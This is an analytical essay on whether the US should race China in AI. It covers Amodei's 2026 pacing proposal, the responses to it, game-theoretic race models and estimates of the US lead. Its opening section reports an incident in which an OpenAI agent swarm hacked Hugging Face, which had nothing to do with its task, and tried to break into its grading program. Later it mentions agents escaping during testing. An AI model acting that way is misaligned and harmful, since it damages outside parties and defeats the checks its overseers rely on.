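# Would Foreign AI Developers Slow Down? National Differences in Safety Commitments and the Case for Racing

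## The argument and the terms it uses

The race argument is that a safety-minded AI developer or country must keep pace because foreign rivals will not slow down. Americans usually apply it to China. It took hold after 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and technology companies soon used it to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later wrote, in an essay against AI safety rules, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Neither man was looking for a way to slow down, and the argument is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who think AI could do great harm and would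 like more time, but still conclude that they can take very little.

The argument concerns only a few companies. A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok), which many reports still call xAI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet, so it can count as British or American depending on the question. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have released many open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France are some way behind the frontier.

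### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that since about the summer, models had been doing enough of the work of building their successors to make progress "drastically faster". The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

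His remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) by studying them. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

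The plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, ongoing, employee-like access to its models and processes. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

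Amodei uses the race argument to set a limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He wrote that their pacing "will be limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian states, above all China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes this passage in order to dispute it. A lead here is the number of months by which one country's best models precede equally capable models from another. Amodei argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In January 2026, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he had thought slowing down fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on while democracies held back. By September he treated the same concern as a limit on the size of a slowdown and no longer as a reason against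 having one.

His competitors agreed quickly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* also quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk said that he shared Amodei's concerns. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct"; The Tribune's *Direction is correct* prints his full statement. But in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), a question-and-answer piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht pointed out that the industry had no agreed standard for "paced" development. The term could mean capability thresholds, a cap on computing power, or a rule about how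 companies divide resources between selling current models and building new ones. Three days after the essay, he had seen little substantive engagement with Amodei's ideas from the other companies.

President Trump refused the next day. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails" on the technology but said, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that by 14 September he was calling the warnings a hoax in a live phone call with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. House Speaker Mike Johnson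 accepted the need for some guardrails but said that if Congress rushed into regulating, "we will lose the race to China".

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). The remark reads like an answer to Amodei's essay, but he made it four days before the essay appeared. He did answer Amodei on 15 September, before a House committee. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he urged Congress not to exempt the laboratories from liability, "which is what they are asking for". In his essay, Amodei had asked instead for a narrow waiver to let competitors hold certain conversations about safety that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Developers would remain as liable as before for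 harm done by their models.

In October, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported, Bessent told Axios that the United States could not let China overtake it, that the aim was to accelerate AI safely, and that executives who call for a slowdown should go ahead and do so. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had made a similar point in September, telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Officials thus held both that the country must not slow down and that any company in it was free to, which is consistent only if few companies do.

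### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the race argument runs like this:

1. Rivals will not slow down.
2. Their pace does not depend on the leader's.
3. The lead is too short to spend on a slowdown.
4. A rival's win would be worse than the added risk of racing.
5. No agreement to slow down together could be checked.

The argument concludes that the leader must keep pace. This conclusion needs all five premises, or nearly all. If rivals would slow down on their own or in response to the leader, the leader would lose little by slowing. A leader with a long enough lead could slow down and still stay ahead. Racing has no point if a rival's win would be no worse than the accident that racing makes more likely. Rivals who refuse to slow down alone might do so together, under an agreement that each could verify. The premises about dependence and the lead are matters of degree, and they interact: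 the more a follower relies on the leader, the longer a short lead will last.

Beijing's first response supports the premise that rivals will not slow. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal fearmongering. Scott Singer, the other contributor to the Carnegie piece, attributed this to geopolitics and thought the position might well change as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The conduct of Chinese developers is better evidence than the ministry's statement, because the developers train the models. Some of their staff reason as Americans do. In a September post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models "would develop all the same". Two sides can each keep going because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer to slow. In that case,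 what a rival's refusal to slow justifies depends on the payoffs, so the game theory of races is more relevant than quotations.

People rarely state the premise that the follower's pace is independent of the leader's, and it may be the weakest of the five. Fast following means progressing more cheaply by learning from a leader's models, methods and data. One form is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On the day Bessent gave his warning, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without fast following. If that is roughly right, an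 American slowdown would slow China too, though not by the same amount. Amodei seems to accept this. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he wants governments to stop unauthorised distillation. There would be little reason to stop it if Chinese progress did not draw on American models. His warning could still be sound, because a follower that has caught up can keep progressing alone, though more slowly.

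Whether the lead is too short to use for a slowdown is partly a question of measurement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a count of months misses the main American advantage, which is about nine times as much compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and under his own rule a lead of six or seven months is not enough for that unless the lead grows or China slows as well. He wants the lead to grow, and according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he believes that tighter controls on chips and better security could widen it over the next three to five years. The swarm he fears could arrive sooner, in six to twelve months.

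Qian's objection is more basic. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to start pacing, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei himself wants the lead "as large as possible". If no lead is ever large enough, its length has no bearing on whether to start pacing, and better estimates of it will not settle that question.

The fourth premise is a comparison, but those who assert it tend to describe only the Chinese side. Anthropic has declared that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. He argues that projects tied to the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they escaped those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*,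 accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in and how long it would last. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories and trained units as well as a good model. He also points out that Amodei is inconsistent in describing AI as something that may escape human control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient instrument of the state when he writes about China. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might itself be dangerous if Beijing thought it was running out of time and acted against Taiwan or American interests.

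The military half of Amodei's case is hard to test in advance. The alignment half is easier to test because it depends on whether Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones, and their testing, publications and incidents give some evidence about this. Trump and Amodei agree about China but disagree about how much risk racing adds. Trump puts it near zero, while Amodei thinks it is high enough to justify giving up part of the lead.

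Singer calls the science of verifying agreements nascent, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for the tools that pacing would require. Amodei ranks possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models for acute risks before release; a speed limit on AI that builds better AI; and a general slowdown or pause, where the incentive to cheat could be enormous. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks a deal must either come with strong verification or be modest enough that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

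Washington and Beijing have begun with modest cooperation. In November Bessent described a new dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel needs far less verification than a limit on the pace of AI development, so it would be little evidence of whether such a limit could be enforced.

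### What counts as slowing down

"Slowdown" covers measures with very different consequences, and the race argument may hold against one and fail against another. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or testing of the most capable models. Senator Bernie Sanders called the executives' agreement a start and asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Pacing keeps training going at a lower speed, for example through limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. The race argument is strongest against a long pause, which would put more of the lead at risk.

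A release delay, by contrast, lets development continue while the developer holds a finished model back from the public for longer, so capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. Followers have no new models to learn from during the delay. In ChinaTalk's illustration, fast following is worth about six months to Chinese developers. If American companies hold their models back for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of material to learn from, and the relative balance may hardly change. The American companies would lose some revenue. A release delay also does not prevent harm that arises during development, such as agents that escape while a company is still testing them.

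Testing, disclosure and outside evaluation usually take less time than any of these, but they do take some. Altman expects monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe) to slow progress. But Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without asking anyone in China for a matching promise. A politician who cites the race as a reason to oppose a testing rule ought to show that the rule would take more time than the lead allows. Johnson gave no such estimate when he warned about regulation.

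A unilateral slowdown is one by a single company or country without an agreement that others will do the same. A country that slows alone may lose ground to China, while a company that slows alone first loses ground to competitors at home. Leicht similarly says that if one major American developer stayed outside the consensus, almost as much risk would remain as before. This supports domestic rules as much as it supports racing China.

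### Wishes, promises and conduct

A government's wishes, a developer's promises and a developer's conduct are different things, though people arguing about who would slow down often treat them as the same. In September the White House wanted AI development to move fast, while leaders at several of the largest American companies said they wanted it to move more slowly. Likewise, the Chinese foreign ministry's scorn doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba tests before a release.

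A safety commitment is a public promise by a developer about testing, safeguards, disclosure or stopping, and it is voluntary unless a law backs it. Developers often gather these promises in a safety framework, a published document listing which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a promise if rivals proceed without matching safeguards. Such a clause makes the race argument part of company policy, though the rivals it covers can be domestic as well as foreign.

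Promises of this sort can be hard to enforce. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move. Actions are easier to verify, such as stopping a training run, holding back a release or giving an evaluator access. The statements of September 2026 included few such actions. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed pausing some tests, not that it had paused any, and Anthropic's one immediate commitment, to let evaluators in, did not in itself slow anything down.

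## When a rival's refusal to slow makes racing the better choice

Even if Chinese developers will not slow down whatever anyone else does, racing is not necessarily the better choice for American developers. Racing improves their chance of reaching very powerful AI first, but it also makes a catastrophe that would hurt both countries more likely. Whether they should race depends mostly on how much worse a Chinese win would be than an American one, and how much danger a second racer adds when another country is already racing.

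### A worked example

In a simple model, two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. Each country values a catastrophe, such as an AI system that escapes everyone's control, at 0, its own safe win at 1, and its rival's safe win at v, a number between 0 and 1. When v is near 0, losing is almost as bad as catastrophe, and when v is near 1, it hardly matters who wins. The chance of catastrophe in this model is 5% if both countries slow down, 20% if one races, and 30% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone always wins, and when both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers are only illustrative, and different ones would change the thresholds below.

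Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of the win that follows. If both countries slow, each gets 0.95(1 + v)/2. A country that races alone gets 0.8, and one that slows alone gets 0.8v. If both race, each gets 0.7(1 + v)/2.

| What the two countries do | v = 0.2 | v = 0.7 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.570 | 0.808 | 0.855 |
| One's own country races alone | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
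| One's own country slows alone | 0.160 | 0.560 | 0.640 |
| Both race | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.630 |

With v at 0.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had slowed. A country whose rival slows gets 0.8 by racing and 0.57 by slowing. If the rival races, it gets 0.42 by racing and only 0.16 by slowing. So both race and get 0.42, when they could have had 0.57 by both slowing. The race argument is correct in this game as long as no agreement is possible, though both countries would gain from one that held.

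With v at 0.7 the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. If the rival slows, slowing is slightly better than racing (0.808 against 0.8). If the rival races, racing is better (0.595 against 0.56). Doubt can therefore make both countries race, even though each would slow if it were sure the other would. A country would have to be at least 82% sure of the other for slowing to be the better choice. With v at 0.75, the threshold falls to 29%. Liu Shengyu's reason for not slacking off, that other companies would carry on anyway, fits this game well because it would no longer apply if they stopped.

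When v is 0.8, slowing is the best choice whatever the rival does, a situation game theorists call harmony. If the rival races, racing too raises a country's chance of winning from zero to one half. That gain is worth 0.07 here, but the loss from the extra danger is 0.08, so the rival's refusal to slow is not a reason to race.

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when v is below about 0.68, a stag hunt when v is between about 0.68 and 0.78, and a harmony game when v is higher. Someone could therefore correctly predict what Beijing will do and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

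### How much danger the second racer adds

The harmony result depends on the risk rising from 20% to 30% when the second country also races. If the risk stayed at 20%, racing against a racing rival would have an expected value of 0.4(1 + v), compared with 0.8v for slowing. Racing would then be better for every v below 1, because slowing would give up the chance of winning without reducing the risk.

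Two published models make this assumption. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the shared risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt (which they call a coordination game) when it is smaller. For example, if A is 1, B is 0.4 and x is 0.2, the threshold for c is 0.18. In both games,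 a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows from their assumption that one country accelerating causes the full loss, and they list dropping that assumption as a possible extension.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for a ban on building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The people it argues against include the writer Hunter Ash and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be too unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. The post quotes Ash as arguing that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded.

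In the post, a world where nobody builds scores 0, winning scores W, losing scores −W and doom scores D, a large negative number. Building alone beats joint restraint only while the chance of doom is below W/(W + |D|). Ash's 50% threshold is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, but the threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the threshold the countries are in a stag hunt, so an agreement could hold if each side could check on the other. The game is still not harmony, in which slowing is best whatever the rival does, because only the first AI can cause doom in this model. The post's author accepts, in a reply to a reader, that it could be harmony if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom.

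The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't refute someone who believes Chinese developers have already decided to race. Answering that person requires showing that American racing would add to the danger anyway. If American companies lead and have far more computing power, it seems unlikely that their racing would add none.

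### When the danger depends on who wins

So far, a win by either country has been equally likely to end in catastrophe. A supporter of racing would object that this omits the main point, that the rival is less careful. Suppose v is still 0.8 but a rival's win is always ten percentage points more dangerous than one's own. When both slow, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one's own country wins and 15% if the rival does, and the other cases shift in the same way. If the rival races, racing then yields 0.59 and slowing yields 0.56. If the rival slows, slowing still yields more than racing, 0.815 to 0.8. The ten-point difference in safety therefore changes the game from harmony to a stag hunt.

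National differences in safety practice, where anyone has measured them, affect the race argument most for a country that would otherwise be near the boundary between racing and slowing. By the same arithmetic, if the careless country also values the other side's win at 0.8, it does best to slow whatever the careful country does, because its own victory is the more dangerous one. If the careful country races, the careless one gets 0.64 by slowing and 0.58 by racing too. But a country that takes few precautions may do so because it thinks the danger is small, in which case its own estimates would differ.

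Countries also choose how careful to be, and a close race can change that choice. Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e (the v of the example) for a rival's safe win, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions does.

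At equilibrium, no team gains by changing its safety level s, given what the others do. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and making that win riskier lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en.

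If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When μ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and only its lead over the runner-up, Δ, affects how careful it is. It can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, again capped at 1. At that level, the runner-up could win only by cutting its own precautions so far that it would rather let the leader win. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, and a longer formula covers higher values of μ. The leader can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger or the teams are less hostile.

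With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is then more likely to include a strong team that can win while being careful. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because teams that know where they stand can tell when taking a risk would help them. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity, and when teams are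 moderately hostile, knowing everyone's can be safer.

These percentages come from a model in which teams move once, are equally hostile to one another, and cannot make agreements, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the model's result about the number of teams applies to domestic as well as foreign rivals. American companies are separate teams, and a race among them would weaken precautions even if China had no AI industry.

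Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how large that domestic effect could be by modelling three competing laboratories while AI takes over AI research. Each laboratory gains the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the danger. When they race, they get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the same share of research for all three, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%. The 75% is an input from an illustrative scenario, so the gap between the two cases is more informative than either figure. Gan also finds that one laboratory slowing alone achieves far less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

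### Races in which the players can respond

Real developers watch each other and adjust, which changes the result on information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Among outcomes of the kind they study, they find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Faster progress in safety research and more patience also favour pacing.

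In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can use it only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating and respond, so their model fits better where there is any prospect of an agreement.

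In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome, the leader pauses even though the firm behind it always races, which is a direct counterexample to the race argument. The leader advances a chosen distance past the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. It can do this because the danger in this model comes only from the most advanced system, so a follower adds none until it draws level. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might extend to the United States and China. The fit is imperfect because no firm in their model can win permanently, and a country that expects the winner to dominate forever has more to lose by waiting.

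In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for a winner that takes everything. Two states choose between pausing, which they treat as safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They get the three games of the worked example (they call the one that includes the prisoner's dilemma "preemption") and a lopsided fourth, in which the leader fears catastrophe and pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. American supporters of racing fear exactly this fourth case. A pause becomes easier to sustain as the harm from losing control rises and the winner's advantage shrinks. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, because more people now take the risk seriously.

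*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry about laggards. Players chose between safe and unsafe development each round, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Unsafe development always earned more points within a round. Over the whole game, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 each, reduced by the risk of losing them all. Both players therefore did better by staying safe if that risk exceeded about 13%. The trailing players' behavior suggests that a wider American lead could make Chinese developers less careful, though governments may act differently from people playing for points.

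### How bad a rival's win would be

The remaining dispute is over v, which Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues is low. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. Powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control the population, and to exports of such technology to other autocracies. It also says that China's military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. A lead in AI might also widen itself by speeding up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

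Its most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it is writing about and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, but that doesn't make the example wrong.

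The paper also warns against calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This matters for v because, if there is no finish line, a country that falls behind can recover, and a period of Chinese leadership would be much less bad than permanent domination.

In *AI Race*, a response to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, Prasad and Welch agree that there is no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that being behind at any moment is dangerous in an indefinite race, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, whereas it doesn't matter who is ahead halfway through a marathon. If Xi Jinping believed he had a temporary advantage, he might move against Taiwan while it lasted. They make an exception if safety concerns about AI become overwhelming, but people who fear catastrophe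 disagree about whether those concerns are overwhelming.

Some critics doubt that winning the race would bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a competitor might steal the leader's model, or sabotage or attack its data centres. Explosive progress might give one country a huge lead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its own AI. In their illustrative payoffs, these risks lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint. Racing is then no better than restraint against a rival that holds back, though it is still the best reply to one that races.

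Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat a great power would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive. If so, an American win would be worth less than supporters of racing assume, and the gap between it and a rival's win would shrink. Supporters could fairly reply that American courts and elections would at least put up some resistance, but a secret, hurried project would give them little chance to do so.

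The two sides often answer different questions. Anthropic gives good reasons to think a Chinese lead would be bad, but it does not compare that outcome with a catastrophe. In the worked example, setting v at 0.2 means that a safe Chinese win lies four-fifths of the way down from a safe American win to catastrophe. If catastrophe means human extinction, that is a very strong claim, which requires believing that domination would be harsh, worldwide and close to permanent. If it means something milder, such as a wave of cyberattacks, v could easily be that low or even negative. According to a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, governments will race even when the risk of catastrophe is high, because certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse to them.

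The value of v also varies from person to person. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, though the researchers and investors involved might care a lot. Someone in a third country may likewise see less difference between an American win and a Chinese one than an official in Washington does.

### The security dilemma

A rival's refusal to slow can also be a response to one's own racing. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, an idea that Abraham and colleagues trace to Robert Jervis's 1978 work. One country arms itself to be safer. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe than before. The problem is worst when the means of attack and defence look the same.

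The same AI model can often be used for both defense and attack. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Describing the same model, a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make racing look necessary also make it dangerous. People who want to race usually assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. An adversary would stay calm only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could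 win, which would mean that the race was close. This argument works only against people who hold those assumptions. Someone who expects gradual economic and military gains has less to fear from a pre-emptive strike, but also less reason to hurry.

Grace has argued since *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that slowing deserves more thought than it gets. In *Time*, she argued that AI need not be an arms race, because one side can always get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. The analogy depends on a second sprinter making the ice more likely to break, since walking would save nobody if Bob were certain to break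 it alone.

She returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), separating what people do from what it is in their interest to do. Several cities may be hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, each afraid that its enemies will get a bigger one. Their haste doesn't make it wise to haul in another when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Likewise, evidence that Chinese companies are moving fast doesn't show that racing is wise, since they may be mistaken about what AI will bring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds it far from clear that China is even trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

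The case for racing also depends on how close the competitors are. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. They argue that a runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They wrote this after DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a model that matched some of the best American ones. They thought the narrower gap was a reason to cooperate rather than race, because a country that may well lose has more to gain from a truce.

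Roussel and colleagues, on the other hand, find that the temptation to race is greatest when two states are nearly level. Both views can be right, because near parity each side has the most to gain from a truce and also from breaking it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a truce gets harder to keep over time, because the stock of chips keeps growing and a secret project would need less and less time to reach the capability level at which the truce froze development. A long lead makes it safer to slow down without a truce, but by Goldstein and Salib's reasoning it also makes racing more attractive.

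## How long the American lead is and how much of it a slowdown would cost

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about four to ten months. Many build on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Through the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four months to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. American companies built every model that led the index in that period.

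The American lead seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened again in the autumn. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found leading Chinese models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported in September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may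 fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put the gap at six to seven months, and the article suggested it might grow to nine.

Chinese models came closest to American ones in the summer. In June the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, which matched a Western model only about four months older. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July and within hours became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. So K3 usually lost to the strongest American model in the comparison, even on tests its maker chose. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes a joint American and British assessment that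 found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

### Why the measures disagree

The smallest published gap is also the least informative. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on Arena, down from 17% in 2023, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Heffernan gives the underlying ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for its nearest Chinese rival. These work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference between them means very little. A difference of 39 points means that users prefer the American model in about 56% of decided comparisons. That can help a company judge whether its customers would notice a switch, but it doesn't show how many months China would need to build a model as capable as the best American one, which is what a government needs to know.

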